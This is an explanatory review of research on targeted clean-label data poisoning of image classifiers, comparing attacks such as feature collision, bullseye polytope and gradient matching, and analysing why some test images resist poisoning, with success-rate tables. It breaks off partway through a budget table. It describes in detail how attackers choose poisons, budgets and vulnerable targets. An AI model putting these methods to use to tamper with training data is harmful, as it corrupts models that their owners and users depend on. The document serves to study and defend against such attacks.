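# Why some test images are much harder than others to flip through targeted data poisoning

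## What targeted data poisoning is and how its success is measured

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker alters a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model gives one chosen input a chosen wrong answer and behaves normally on everything else. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "frog" or "airplane". Under the same attack and with the same resources, some images flip to the wrong class every time, while others rarely do.

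An image classifier is a neural network that learns from a training set of labelled images. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, to lower a loss, which measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. Developers then check the network on test images not used in training. The attacker picks one of these test images, the target image, and does not alter it. Its correct label is the true class, and the wrong label the attacker wants is the poison class. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) give the example of a security system that classifies luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe and can alter only a few of the system's training images. If the attack works, the system does well in all its ordinary tests but classifies that bag as safe.

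An attacker could plausibly tamper with training data, because many large image collections come from the open web. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a demonstration by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

The share of the training set that the attacker controls is the poisoning budget, written ε and often set at 1%. With no other restriction the attack would be trivial: add the target image itself under the wrong label, and the network will memorise it. Researchers therefore usually confine the attacker to clean-label poisons. These are training images, normally from the poison class, that the attacker changes too slightly for people to notice and whose labels stay correct. To turn an airplane into a "frog", the attacker doctors pictures of frogs. A cap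 on the change to any one pixel, commonly 8 or 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, is supposed to keep the changes invisible. (Several papers write ε for this pixel limit too, which makes their numbers easy to misread.)

Some early poisons were not clean. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) shows a poisoned image of a cat that is unrecognisable as a cat. But human inspection does not help much under tighter limits on how much an image can be changed. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that kept their correct labels.

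An attempt succeeds only if the retrained model assigns the target image to the poison class. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. Any other wrong answer counts as a failure, which can lower the ASR because, as Geiping and colleagues observe, the model usually stops predicting the true label before it starts predicting the poison class.

### Neighbouring attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "data poisoning" in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for any attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies training samples. This includes indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. The model's owner can notice such damage by testing the model. A targeted attack barely changes overall accuracy. In an experiment in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues,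 2018), accuracy started at 99.5% and fell by 0.2% on average.

Backdoor attacks also poison the training data, but the attacker plants a trigger there, such as a small patch, and later adds the same trigger to any input they want the model to misclassify. The attacker therefore needs access to the model's inputs as well as its training set. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, leave backdoors out of their study of difficult images because a backdoor's difficulty depends largely on the trigger. With adversarial examples, the attacker makes a small change to the test image itself to fool a model trained on clean data.

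### The two-level problem

Write P for the set of poisons and w for the network's weights. The attacker's task is then:

> choose P to minimise loss(target image, poison class; w\*),
> where w\* is the w that minimises loss(training set containing P; w)

The attacker's goal, in the first line, is for the trained model to label the target image with the poison class. The second line is the victim's ordinary training. The attacker can influence w\* only through P.

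Researchers have solved this problem directly for simple models such as support vector machines, but they cannot do so for deep networks. To find out how a small change to one pixel of one poison would affect the final prediction, the attacker would have to trace the change through every step of training, and even a modest run on a small dataset has over 15,000 steps. The MetaPoison attack traced only a couple of steps at a time, across 24 copies of the network, but Geiping and colleagues estimated that it still needed nearly 8,900 passes through the training data.

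Practical attacks solve an easier substitute problem and rely on its solution also working for the original. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that the image is hard to flip within the budget, because the substitute may suit that image badly and a different set of poisons might have worked.

### Three approximations

In **feature collision**, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, the attacker alters a frog picture so that it still looks like a frog to people but its features are close to those of the target airplane. Features are the list of numbers that a classifier's earlier layers compute from a picture, and they can be treated as a point in a "feature space". The last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in that space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) uses the same two classes to explain that training moves the boundary to put the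 poison frogs on the frog side, and the airplane beside them ends up there too.

When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a dog-versus-fish classifier, one poison per target was enough to flip all 1,099 targets, and it rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. They attribute the perfect success rate to the last layer having 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit, which let it accommodate any poison. Because every attack succeeded, the experiment could not show whether some images were harder to flip than others. When all the layers could change, one poison was no longer enough. The early layers adjusted until the features of the poison, an altered frog image, were back among those of other frogs, while the features of the target airplane stayed in place. The attack then took around 50 poisons, each with a faint overlay of the target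 image.

Feature collision can also fail because two networks compute different features, so a poison that sits beside the target in the attacker's copy may lie far from it in the victim's. **Bullseye polytope** (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) surrounds the target with several poisons. If a flat boundary leaves all of them on the frog side, everything between them is on that side too, including the target. An earlier attack, convex polytope, used the same geometry but stopped as soon as the poisons enclosed the target, which often left it near the edge. Bullseye polytope matches the average of the poisons' features to the target's, which leaves some room on every side in case the victim's network places them differently. It is also about 12 times faster than convex polytope, which needed about 17 GPU-hours to make five poisons.

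**Gradient matching**, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, is meant for networks trained from scratch, which have no fixed feature space to aim at. Each training step uses the gradient of the loss to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The attacker wants to reproduce the steps that a mislabelled copy of the target would cause, but isn't allowed to add that copy to the training data. Instead, the attacker uses a model trained on clean data to compute the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, then adjusts the poisons until their combined gradient aligns with it. Ordinary training on the poisons then changes the weights roughly as if the mislabelled target were in the data.

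Geiping and colleagues prove that, as long as the two directions stay aligned and the steps are small enough, every step that lowers the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's. The alignment may not hold, because they enforce it at only one setting of the weights and the victim's training passes through thousands of others. In their measurements, however, the alignment stayed positive on average throughout the training of a poisoned ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, whereas in one trained on clean data it disappeared after the first phase.

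### Datasets and training settings

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in 10 classes, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels. A 1% poisoning budget is therefore 500 images, which is a tenth of the poison class if they all come from it. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, so the 250 poisons that Schwarzschild and colleagues allow there are only 0.25% of the training data but as many images as half a class.

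The victim may train a network from scratch on the poisoned data, or may take a network that somebody else has trained, freeze it, and fit a new last layer on top (a form of transfer learning). Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark that tests attacks in both settings with a pixel limit of 8. For the frozen networks they also compare a victim whose network the attacker knows with a victim who uses a different one. Their success rates, in per cent:

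| Attack | CIFAR-10: new last layer, known network | CIFAR-10: new last layer, unknown network | CIFAR-10: from scratch | TinyImageNet: new last layer, known network | TinyImageNet: new last layer, unknown network | TinyImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |

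Bullseye polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 is very high or very low depending on the column. Gradient matching's success rate also varies. The 26% is an average over three types of network. When Geiping and colleagues ran the basic version of their attack on the same benchmark, it succeeded 45% of the time against the ResNet-18 for which they had made the poisons and 8% of the time against VGG11, a different design. Han and colleagues report 75% against a ResNet-18, using the same number of poisons and the same pixel limit. They ran 20 trials, so the standard error is about ten points, and chance might explain part of the gap between 45% and 75% but probably not all of it.

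NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box in between. Xu and colleagues choose the white-box case because they want to measure the strongest threat. Their attacker knows the clean training data, the network's design and the training scheme, but not the random starting weights, so the same set of poisons can work in one training run and fail in the next.

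Other details of the experiment also affect the measured success rate. Targeted attacks usually replace clean images with altered versions rather than adding new ones. Xu and colleagues note that replacement makes the attack easier because it also removes some clean data, though an outsider could more plausibly add images. A budget expressed as a percentage is a poor basis for comparing attacks across datasets. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend. They also found that success depends on the exact target image. Feature collision worked 92% of the time in a reconstruction of its original test, but 7% of the time when the only change was mirroring the target image.

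### Averages over random targets

Early papers tested their attacks on a few fixed pairs of classes. Feature collision, for example, was tested mostly on getting airplanes classified as frogs. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success varied greatly between pairs, and their benchmark draws targets and poison classes at random, 100 times for most tests. Geiping and colleagues usually draw ten random cases, retrain the victim model eight times on each poisoned CIFAR-10 dataset, and average the results. Averaging over cases is still standard, and the 2026 figures from Han and colleagues are averages over 20 pairs.

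Random draws are an improvement for comparing attacks. Researchers adopted them knowing that some target images are easier to poison than others. Geiping and colleagues say so explicitly, and add that testing every combination is infeasible. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images and nine possible poison classes for each, which makes 90,000 possible attacks. Xu and colleagues needed up to an hour and 40 minutes for a gradient-matching run. At that rate, running each attack once would take a single GPU about 17 years.

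An average success rate doesn't show whether some targets are harder to flip than others. If an attack succeeds half the time, every image might flip in half of all training runs, or half the images might always flip while the rest never do. With one training run per target, even the individual results look the same in both cases. Repeated runs can distinguish them, because an image with a 50% chance of flipping in each run has only a 1 in 256 chance of flipping in eight runs in a row.

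Geiping and colleagues had repeated runs, and their error bars give some indication of how much difficulty varied between cases. For feature collision on a small network, they report an average success rate of 52.5% with a standard error of 12.85 points over ten cases. This implies a standard deviation of about 41 points between cases, whereas chance differences in retraining would produce about 18 if all cases were equally hard. Each case also had its own poison class and doctored images, so differences between target images may not explain all of the extra variation.

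Xu and colleagues object to the averages on security grounds. They argue that a defence has to hold in the worst case, and that by the same standard the average overstates the strength of an attack that works only on easy targets. They therefore kept a separate success rate for each combination of target and poison class. Under gradient matching, some of these attacks worked in all eight training runs and others in three or fewer.

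## Attack experiments: how far success differs from image to image

Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching with a 1% budget on the first 100 "plane" images in the CIFAR-10 test set. They tried to get each image misclassified as each of the nine other classes, 900 cases in all, and trained eight networks from different random starts for each case. In *Not All Samples Are Equal*, an earlier version of the same paper, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that they took the images in order of ID number and did not pick them for being easy or hard.

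The attack succeeded in 78.94% of all runs. In 528 of the 900 cases (58.67%), it worked in all eight runs. In 157 cases (17.44%), it worked in at most three of the eight, a success rate below 40%. Across the 372 cases where it failed at least once, the success rate was about 49%.

Eight runs is not many, so luck would produce some spread even if every case were equally hard. Suppose that each run, in every case, succeeds with probability 0.7894. Then:

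> P(8 successes out of 8) = 0.7894⁸ ≈ 0.15
> P(3 or fewer out of 8) = Σ C(8, k) × 0.7894ᵏ × 0.2106⁸⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 3, ≈ 0.013

If all 900 cases had the same chance of success, we would expect about 136 perfect scores and about 12 cases with three successes or fewer. Xu and colleagues found 528 perfect scores and 157 cases with three successes or fewer, a difference too large for luck in retraining to explain.

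Luck could also affect how well the poisons turn out. If all eight networks in a case train on the same set of poisons, one bad set will lower all eight results. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, tested this for their own attack. They made six sets of 500 poisoned dogs, all aimed at the same target bird but from different random seeds, and trained 300 networks on each set. The six distributions of outcomes overlapped almost perfectly. This test covered only one bird and a different attack from gradient matching, but gradient matching has some protection against a bad set. As Geiping and colleagues run it, the attacker starts the optimisation eight times and keeps the poisons that align best.

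Some of the 528 perfect scores may not be due to the poison. If a clean model already classifies a plane as a bird, an attack that aims for "bird" succeeds without doing anything. Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of 9,000 cases from a later analysis for this reason, but they don't mention doing so for the 900. For an image to score eight out of eight without the poison's help, eight clean models would all have to give it the same wrong label, which can happen for only one of its nine poison classes. So at most 100 of the 528 scores, one per image, could have arisen this way, and the real number is probably far smaller because clean models classify most planes correctly.

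### True class and poison class

Each of the 900 cases pairs an image of a plane with a poison class, so the spread in difficulty has two causes. A case may be hard because the image is hard to flip to any class, or because planes are hard to flip to that poison class, such as "truck". We also can't draw conclusions about other true classes from these cases.

A larger experiment by Xu and colleagues helps separate these. From each of the ten classes, they chose the 50 images that clean models label correctly most consistently and the 50 they label correctly least consistently. They again ran gradient matching toward all nine poison classes, eight times per case. For each true class, they then found the poison classes with the lowest and highest average success. These averages exclude the 1,135 free cases. The standard deviations, in brackets, describe the spread between images.

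| True class | Success toward the hardest poison class | Success toward the easiest poison class |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0.57 (0.42) | 0.74 (0.35) |
| Car | 0.83 (0.28) | 0.90 (0.23) |
| Bird | 0.60 (0.42) | 0.84 (0.28) |
| Cat | 0.92 (0.21) | 0.99 (0.05) |
| Deer | 0.86 (0.26) | 0.99 (0.07) |
| Dog | 0.91 (0.19) | 0.98 (0.07) |
| Frog | 0.83 (0.26) | 0.98 (0.07) |
| Horse | 0.69 (0.36) | 0.87 (0.24) |
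| Ship | 0.67 (0.38) | 0.93 (0.19) |
| Truck | 0.80 (0.28) | 0.95 (0.11) |

Cats and dogs are easy targets whatever the poison class. Xu and colleagues link this to clean models' lower accuracy on those classes, 82.66% for cats and 85.73% for dogs. That seems plausible, but deer and frogs are nearly as easy when the attacker picks the right poison class, so accuracy may be only part of the explanation.

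Planes have the lowest figure in both columns, so they look like the most resistant of the ten classes. The 900-case experiment used planes, and the attack mostly failed in 17% of cases. That share would probably be much smaller for cats or dogs.

The poison class matters most for ships, where average success ranges from 0.67 to 0.93, and hardly matters for cars, where it ranges from 0.83 to 0.90. Noise alone would produce some gap between the highest and lowest of nine averages, and it might explain most of the gap for cars. The gap for ships is too large for that, because each average covers up to 100 images and so has a standard error of only 0.02 to 0.04.

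Huang and colleagues had already tried MetaPoison on every combination of true class and poison class, and found that all of them could work. Trucks were the hardest images to flip and frogs the easiest, and trucks also made the weakest poisons. This agrees only partly with the figures for gradient matching, where trucks are in the middle. But to cover so many combinations, they used five target images per class, two training runs for each, and a tenth of the training data. If individual images differ as much as they seem to, five are too few to rank a class.

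Schwarzschild and colleagues describe success as highly dependent on the class pair, but the differences they report are fairly modest. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time on random pairs and 80% on the plane-to-frog pair that its inventors had used. Convex polytope succeeded 88% of the time on random pairs and 83% on frog-to-ship. With standard errors of three to four points, the convex polytope difference could be due to chance.

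### Images within one class

Once the true class and the poison class are fixed, the remaining variation in success comes from the image itself and from luck. The standard deviations in the table measure this variation. When Xu and colleagues pushed planes toward their hardest poison class, average success was 0.57 and the standard deviation between images was 0.42. If all the planes were equally hard, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.18 with eight runs per plane. The highest value possible with that average is 0.50, which would require every plane to flip either always or never, and the real planes come close to that. For ships and their hardest poison class, the standard deviation is 0.38, compared with 0.17 from chance alone.

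These images came from the two extremes of each class, which widens the spread. The 900 planes cases don't have that problem, and the poison class can't explain most of the variation there either. In the table, average success for planes varies only from 0.57 to 0.74 between poison classes, which is much too narrow a range to account for 528 perfect scores and 157 cases that mostly failed.

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner test in an appendix, with both classes fixed and no selection of images. They attacked the first 20 airplanes in the test set, always with poisoned frogs, and trained many networks for each airplane (20 according to the text, 12 according to the caption). They show the success rates only in a chart and call them "highly variable". They conclude that success depends more on the target image than on the pair of classes. The attack works quite differently from gradient matching,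 so this result is useful independent support.

Attack success rates can differ between individual images even when averaged over all the poison classes. Xu and colleagues show three pictures of cars, chosen to illustrate how clean models perform on them, with success rates of 22.22%, 90.28% and 98.61% (16, 65 and 71 successes in 72 runs each).

The first car's sixteen successes could mean that two poison classes always worked and seven never did, in which case the car resists only certain labels. They could also mean that every poison class worked occasionally, so that the car is resistant in general. The standard deviations in the table are ambiguous in the same way, because they combine images that are hard to flip to any class with images that are hard to flip to the particular class used. Separating the two would require all nine success rates for each image.

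### Results for single targets in earlier papers

Before any of these attacks existed, including feature collision, Koh and Liang (2017) noted in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* that some images need more poison than others. An influence function estimates how much the loss on one test image would change if a training image changed slightly. Koh and Liang used these estimates to decide how to alter a training image's pixels, retrained the model, and repeated this up to 100 times. The alterations were so small that they vanished when the image was rounded to ordinary 8-bit colour.

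Their classifier was the dog-versus-fish one on which Shafahi and colleagues later tested feature collision. It labelled 591 of 600 test images correctly, and Koh and Liang attacked each of the 591 separately:

- With one altered training image they flipped 335 of them (57%).
- With two they flipped 77%, or about 120 more.
- With ten they flipped all but one.

For roughly 135 test images, the attack needed between three and ten altered training images. Counting the altered images needed is in some ways more informative than a success rate at a fixed budget, which doesn't distinguish a test image that barely resists the attack from one that would resist ten times the poison.

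Koh and Liang also attacked 30 photographs of the same dog at once, in various poses and against various backgrounds. By altering a single training image, they flipped 16 of the 30. The other 14 kept their label, although the true class, the poison class, the poison and the dog were the same for all 30. However, the attack maximised the average loss over all the photographs, so it may have flipped some at the expense of others.

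Shafahi and colleagues tested whether outliers, images far from the rest of their class, are easier to flip. They reasoned that the network could change its decision on an outlier without getting many other images wrong. They took the 50 airplane images that the clean model classified correctly but with the least confidence, and attacked each with 50 poisoned frog images. The attack succeeded on 70% of them, compared with 53% of random airplanes. The difference is in the direction they expected, but the evidence is weak. If the 53% comes from 30 targets, as in their other experiments of this kind, the 17-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors. They also attacked each outlier only once, so a failure may have been due to chance.

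Averages remained common in later attack papers. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), for example, reports an average over ten random combinations of target and poison. Work on simpler models sometimes focuses on a single test point. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) models the attack as a game about one point, in which the attacker may flip training labels but doesn't know the victim's loss function or weights. This problem is rather different from clean-label attacks on deep networks.

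### Would a better attack flip the resistant images?

The 157 plane cases that mostly failed are hard for gradient matching at a 1% budget. Results from earlier attacks give some reason to doubt that they would be hard for every attack at that budget.

On the dog-and-fish classifier, 43% of the test images survived Koh and Liang's attack with one altered training image. Shafahi and colleagues then ran feature collision on the same task and flipped every target, using one poison image for each. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because they added their poison to the training set instead of altering an image already in it, and they allowed larger pixel changes. But they still flipped every target when they limited the change to each pixel to 2 steps out of 255. The images that survived Koh and Liang's attack were therefore not resistant to poisoning in general.

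Feature collision was in turn a weak attack by later standards. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark tests every attack on the same 100 random cases. With a known, frozen network, feature collision flipped 22 of them and bullseye polytope flipped 85, so at least 63 cases resisted feature collision but not bullseye polytope. Ranking the images by their resistance to feature collision would have put most of them in the "hard" group.

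When the victim fine-tuned the whole network, Shafahi and colleagues reached about 60% success with 50 poisons on their better class pair. Huang and colleagues recreated that setting as closely as they could and reached 100% with about 25 poisons.

Even a single attack can improve a lot without a larger budget. Gradient matching succeeded in 8 of the 100 benchmark cases against VGG11 when Geiping and colleagues made the poisons on one ResNet-18, and in 35 when they used six networks of three different designs, including VGG11. Huang and colleagues found that MetaPoison's poisons kept getting better up to 200 optimisation steps, although their main experiments stopped at 60. To their surprise, making 5,000 poisons and picking 500 at random also worked better than making 500 directly, which means that their standard attack could have succeeded more often.

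A low success rate should therefore be read together with the attack and the budget that produced it. The differences between images are still real. An attacker who has only gradient matching and 500 poisons will find some planes much harder to flip than others. A stronger attack doesn't necessarily erase the differences either, since bullseye polytope still failed in 15 of its 100 cases.

Changing the poison budget alone can take an image from almost never flipping to almost always flipping. In the benchmark's frozen-network test, Schwarzschild and colleagues raised the number of feature-collision poisons from 25 to 250, the size of a whole class in that training set, and success rose from 22% to 93%. Huang and colleagues tested one bird image in 72 training runs at each of three budgets. With no poison, the networks never classified it as a dog. At 0.5%, the outcomes were close to the boundary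 between success and failure, and at 5%, nearly every network classified it as a dog.

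## Predicting difficulty from how clean training goes

Testing whether an image resists poisoning by attacking it takes a lot of computation, and the success rate doesn't explain why the image resists. Xu and colleagues therefore looked for signs of vulnerability in clean models, which anyone with the training data can train without running an attack. They hypothesize that images that are easy to classify are hard to poison.

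The idea comes from simple models such as the support vector machine, which draws one flat boundary between two classes. A small change to the model can move that boundary past a nearby test image. In the 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues argue that distance to the boundary is not enough for neural networks because it ignores how a network changes as it trains, so they look at its predictions during training instead. If networks soon label an image correctly and keep doing so, whatever their random starting weights, a few hundred poisons probably won't change the label. An image whose predicted label keeps switching during ordinary training is probably near a boundary already, so less poison should push it across.

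### Two scores from clean training

Xu and colleagues train M clean networks from different random starts, each for N epochs (passes through the training data). After every epoch they record the label that the network gives the test image. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of these predictions that are correct:

> EPA = (1 / MN) × Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘ,ₙ(x) = y}

Here x is the test image, y is its true class, and fₘ,ₙ is the network from run m after epoch n. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, each score uses 4,000 predictions, from 100 runs of 40 epochs each.

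EPA requires the true label, which a defender may not have for a new image. The dominant prediction score (DPS) uses whichever class the networks predict most often:

> DPS = max over classes k of (1 / MN) × Σₘ Σₙ 1{fₘ,ₙ(x) = k}

Take two invented pictures of cars, three runs and four epochs:

| Picture | Run | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | truck | car | car | car |
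| A | 2 | car | ship | car | car |
| A | 3 | truck | truck | car | car |
| B | 1 | truck | truck | truck | truck |
| B | 2 | car | truck | truck | truck |
| B | 3 | truck | truck | truck | truck |

Eight of the twelve predictions for picture A are "car", so its EPA and DPS are both 0.67. Testing only the finished networks would miss the four wrong predictions, since all three networks end up right. Picture B has an EPA of 1/12, or 0.08, but a DPS of 11/12, or 0.92, because the networks are consistently wrong about it. Going by DPS alone, B looks harder to poison than A, although the networks already label it a truck without any poison.

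EPA cannot exceed DPS, so a low DPS guarantees a low EPA. A high DPS doesn't guarantee a high EPA, but pictures like B are rare at the top of the ranking. The dominant label was the true one for 1,991 of the 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the highest DPS, but for only 911 of the 2,000 with the lowest. The second figure comes from subtracting cumulative counts given by Xu and colleagues.

Both scores can give the same value to images with different training histories. An image has an EPA of 0.75 if every network gets it wrong for ten epochs and right for the next thirty, if a quarter of the networks never learn it, or if its predicted label keeps changing throughout training and is wrong a quarter of the time. Only the last case fits the reasoning behind the hypothesis neatly.

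Computing the scores takes far less compute than running the attacks. One set of 100 clean runs is enough to score all 10,000 test images. If a clean run takes no longer than the slowest gradient-matching run, the full set takes at most a week on one GPU, compared with roughly 17 years for attacking every image toward every class.

### Success at the two extremes

The main test of EPA is the experiment behind the earlier table of true classes and poison classes. It used the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each class, with 72,000 runs of gradient matching in total at a 1% budget. For planes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of runs on high-EPA images and 93.83% of runs on low-EPA images. High-EPA images were harder to flip in the other classes too, though the gap was small for cats and dogs, which nearly always flip at this budget.

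The three cars from the same paper, which flipped in 22.22%, 90.28% and 98.61% of runs, had EPAs of 0.9988, 0.6775 and 0.0275. Clean networks misclassified the first car about five times in 4,000 predictions, the second almost a third of the time and the third nearly always, yet the second and third were about equally easy to flip. Three hand-picked cars are weak evidence, but other results below show the same pattern.

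Free successes, where clean models already predict the poison class, may inflate this gap. The 72,000 runs appear to include the 1,135 free combinations of image and poison class that Xu and colleagues left out of the earlier table. Under the 2025 version's rule, a combination was free if any clean run ended up predicting the poison class.

The effect on the gap is probably small. Nearly all of the 1,135 must belong to low-EPA images, where they make up about a quarter of the 4,500 combinations. Suppose that a quarter of the combinations for low-EPA planes were free and always succeeded. The success rate on the rest would be:

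> (0.938 − 0.252) / (1 − 0.252) ≈ 0.917

Even if half of the combinations would have succeeded without poisoning, the rest would still succeed about 88% of the time, almost twice the rate for high-EPA planes.

Dropping the free combinations only partly solves the problem. If clean models mistake a plane for a bird, an attack that makes them call it a truck doesn't move the image out of its true class. The third car, which clean models also misclassify, flipped in 71 of 72 runs, so the attack can steer such images to almost any label. But a defender who wants to know which correct predictions are at risk gets a better comparison by leaving these images out, because the classifier was already wrong about them.

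### Images that clean models get right

In the transfer-learning experiment, Xu and colleagues froze a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and fitted a new last layer on 250 images from each CIFAR-10 class. They again compared high-EPA with low-EPA targets, but this time used only images that every clean run classified correctly at the end of training. For this test, they computed EPA from the probability the network assigns to the true class and ran each attack once.

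Feature collision succeeded on 1.2% of the high-EPA targets and 28.4% of the low-EPA ones. Bullseye polytope succeeded on 49.8% and 94.7%. So the gap remains when no attack can succeed by default, and it holds for two attacks that work differently from gradient matching.

The attacks also raised the network's confidence in the poison class more for low-EPA images. With feature collision, the average increase was 0.156 for low-EPA images and 0.040 for high-EPA ones. With bullseye polytope, the increases were 0.661 and 0.479. This might mean that the same poisons pull more strongly on low-EPA images. But confidence changes slowly near 0 or 1, so an equally strong pull would also produce a smaller change for an image the network was nearly certain about.

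The images that bullseye polytope flipped had an average EPA of 0.589 (standard deviation 0.255), and those it failed to flip averaged 0.912 (standard deviation 0.148). The ranges within one standard deviation of each average overlap, so EPA did not cleanly separate the two groups.

Xu and colleagues also tried a different network, VGG-13, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and added a middle group:

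| EPA group | Gradient matching, to "car" | Gradient matching, to "bird" | Bullseye polytope, to "car" | Bullseye polytope, to "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.094 | 0.219 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Middle | 0.969 | 0.781 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Low | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.688 | 0.656 |

The gap is even wider here than with the ResNet-18, but these groups are small. Every figure is a multiple of 1/32, which is what four images with eight runs each would produce.

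Bullseye polytope hardly ever flips images in the middle-EPA group, but gradient matching flips them almost as reliably as images in the low-EPA group. EPA ranks the images correctly by difficulty for both attacks, but the value at which they become hard to flip depends on the attack, so no single EPA value can mark an image as safe.

### Does the final confidence give the same information?

EPA takes 100 training runs. A much simpler score would be the confidence in the true class at the end of training. Xu and colleagues tested this by trying to turn planes into birds. They compared high-EPA planes with planes of somewhat lower EPA, and admitted to the second group only planes that the network classified correctly with confidence above 0.98:

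| Planes | Final confidence | Average EPA | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9985 | 0.9955 | 0.468 |
| Lower EPA | 0.9999 | 0.9249 | 0.905 |

The experiment can't support the paper's conclusion that final confidence does not predict poisoning difficulty, because the two groups have almost the same confidence by design. It does show that EPA carries information that final confidence lacks, which is useful. Clean networks also classify all of these images as planes with near-total confidence, so the attack can't have succeeded just because the networks were already likely to misclassify them.

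Other results suggest that confidence does give some indication of difficulty. The 50 plane images that Shafahi and colleagues chose because the network classified them with low confidence flipped more often than random planes, although that difference could be due to chance. In the transfer-learning experiment, the clean network's confidence in the poison class averaged 0.142 for targets that feature collision flipped and 0.012 for those it did not. With bullseye polytope, the averages were 0.043 and 0.001. So a defender with one frozen network and no training history could still learn something about a target's difficulty from the network's confidence.

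The two groups of planes differ surprisingly little in training history. An EPA of 0.9955 means about 18 wrong predictions in 4,000, or fewer than one for every five runs. An EPA of 0.9249 means about 300, or three per run. An image would have an EPA of 0.925 if every network misclassified it for the first three epochs and then got it right for the remaining 37. The planes that flipped 90% of the time may therefore be ones that networks learn in the fourth epoch instead of the first and classify correctly from then on. Alternatively, their predicted labels may waver later in training. Only the second explanation fits the idea that the image sits near a shifting boundary, but EPA is an average and can be the same in both cases.

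### Ordinary images

Most images lie between the extremes. Xu and colleagues drew 200 planes at random and calculated the correlation between each score and the attack success rate. A correlation of −1 would mean that success falls in a perfect straight line as the score rises, and 0 would mean no straight-line relation. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in success that the score accounts for:

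| Attack | Correlation with EPA | Share of variation | Correlation with DPS | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | −0.144 | 2% | −0.095 | 1% |
| Bullseye polytope | −0.511 | 26% | −0.390 | 15% |

Under gradient matching, EPA is almost no help in predicting how hard a randomly chosen plane image is to flip. With 200 images, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.07 in either direction, so −0.144 is barely distinguishable from no relation and −0.095 is indistinguishable from it. Xu and colleagues' claim that these figures confirm DPS as a reliable substitute for EPA is fair for bullseye polytope but too strong for gradient matching.

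Poisoning succeeded 47% of the time at one extreme of EPA and 94% at the other, yet the correlation in between is −0.144, probably in part because the relation is not linear. High-EPA planes flipped to "bird" 47% of the time, while planes with an EPA around 0.92 flipped 90% of the time. Low-EPA planes in the main test, which covered all nine poison classes, reached only 94%. Almost the whole change in success seems to happen in the last few hundredths of the scale. A rank correlation would have been a fairer test of EPA, but Xu and colleagues don't report one.

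High-EPA images also differ greatly from one another. In the plane-to-bird test, the standard deviation of the success rate within the high-EPA group was 0.37, so some of these planes must flip nearly every time. Resistant images are common in the high-EPA group, but EPA doesn't identify which images they are. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that EPA predicts difficulty poorly among images with similar EPA.

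EPA can't be compared across classes either. In the budget test below, high-EPA dog images flipped 96% of the time at a 1% budget, slightly more often than low-EPA plane images.

EPA also does not depend on the poison class. To address this, the 2025 version counts how often clean networks predict the poison class during training, which Xu and colleagues call the poison prediction area. For each true class, they compared the poison classes with the highest and lowest average success. The clean networks had predicted the easier poison class more often in only one of the ten true classes (frog) and the harder one more often in six, with three ties. These results do not fit the idea that difficulty depends on nearby boundaries, because an image should then flip most easily to the label that networks already confuse it with.

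This is only weak evidence against the boundary explanation, because the differences are small compared with the variation between images. The largest difference is for deer, where the averages are 0.017 and 0.004, with standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.007. The comparison also leaves out combinations in which a clean run ended on the poison class, where confusion is strongest.

### Smaller and larger budgets

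Because dog images nearly always flip at a 1% poisoning budget, Xu and colleagues attacked them again with a smaller one. In a second test, they lowered the budget for ten low-EPA CIFAR-10 images and raised it for ten high-EPA ones. All these attacks used gradient matching.

| Budget | Poisoned images | Dogs, high EPA | Dogs, low EPA | Second test, high EPA | Second test, low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
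| 0.1% | 50 | 0.263 | 0.662 | – | 0.700 |
| 0.25% | 125 | 0.588 | 0.950 | – | 0.975 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 0.738 | 0.963 | – | 0.975 |
| 0.75% | 375 | 0.963 | 1.000 | – | 0.950 |
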